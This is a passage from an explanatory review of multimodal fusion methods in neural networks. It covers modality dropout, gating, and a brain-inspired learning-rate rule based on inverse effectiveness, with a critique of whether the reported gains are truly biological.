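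A plainer method helped both networks. During training, modality dropout hides one randomly chosen kind of image in 30% of cases, so the network can't depend on any one of them. It raised the scores by 0.023 and 0.021. (The Mamba averages are less certain, because most of its configurations had only one training run per split of the data.)

Other tests of gates have given small or uneven gains. In *Guided Co-Attention with Adaptive Gating for Multimodal Medical Data Fusion* (2026), a gate raised accuracy from 95.58% to 95.73%, less than the variation between training runs. It helped more with the number of cases detected at a fixed false-alarm rate. *CORTEG* (2026) compared a gate with plain averaging for combining two kinds of brain-recording signal. The gate was significantly better in three of six comparisons, and the researchers kept averaging as their default.

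A more directly biological method comes from He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating brain-inspired mechanisms for multimodal learning in artificial intelligence*. They took inverse effectiveness, the finding that multisensory neurons gain proportionally more from a second sense when each sense alone is weak, and turned it into a training rule. The rule multiplies each update to the fusion layer, which combines sight and sound, by

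$$\xi = \gamma\left[1 + \tanh\left(1 - \frac{S_{single}}{S_{both}}\right)\right]$$

Here $S_{both}$ is the average probability that the network gives to the right answer when it uses both modalities, $S_{single}$ is the average when it uses each modality separately, and $\gamma$ scales the multiplier. With $\gamma = 1$, $S_{single} = 0.3$ and $S_{both} = 0.6$ give a multiplier of 1.46, so the fusion layer learns faster than usual. If $S_{single} = 0.6$ and $S_{both} = 0.5$, the multiplier is 0.80 and the layer learns more slowly than usual.

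This improved most results. On Kinetics-Sounds, a set of video clips of human actions, accuracy rose from 51.6% to 56.2% with the simplest kind of fusion, and from 55.3% to 63.2% with the best one. On a dataset where accuracy was already near 98%, it changed very little and in one case fell slightly.

The training rule resembles the brain less closely than its description suggests. A multisensory neuron responds differently to a faint light and a bright one as it receives them. The rule changes only how fast the fusion layer learns, and after training the layer treats every input the same way. The rule therefore does not strengthen the fusion if the sound becomes noisy later.

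The gains may also come from faster learning early in training, because the multiplier starts high and then falls, which is much like giving the fusion layer a higher learning rate at the start. The main experiments add the rule to existing methods, including one that sets a separate learning rate for each modality, but don't compare it with ordinary tuning of the fusion layer's learning rate. So it's unclear whether the biological idea or the extra tuning produced the improvement.

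None of these studies shows a brain-inspired method beating an equally well-tuned method that wasn't inspired by the brain. Inverse effectiveness also may not need to be built in. According to *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration*, ordinary feedforward networks develop it on their own when they learn multisensory tasks. It may be a by-product of combining signals well, in which case copying it wouldn't necessarily make a network combine them better.
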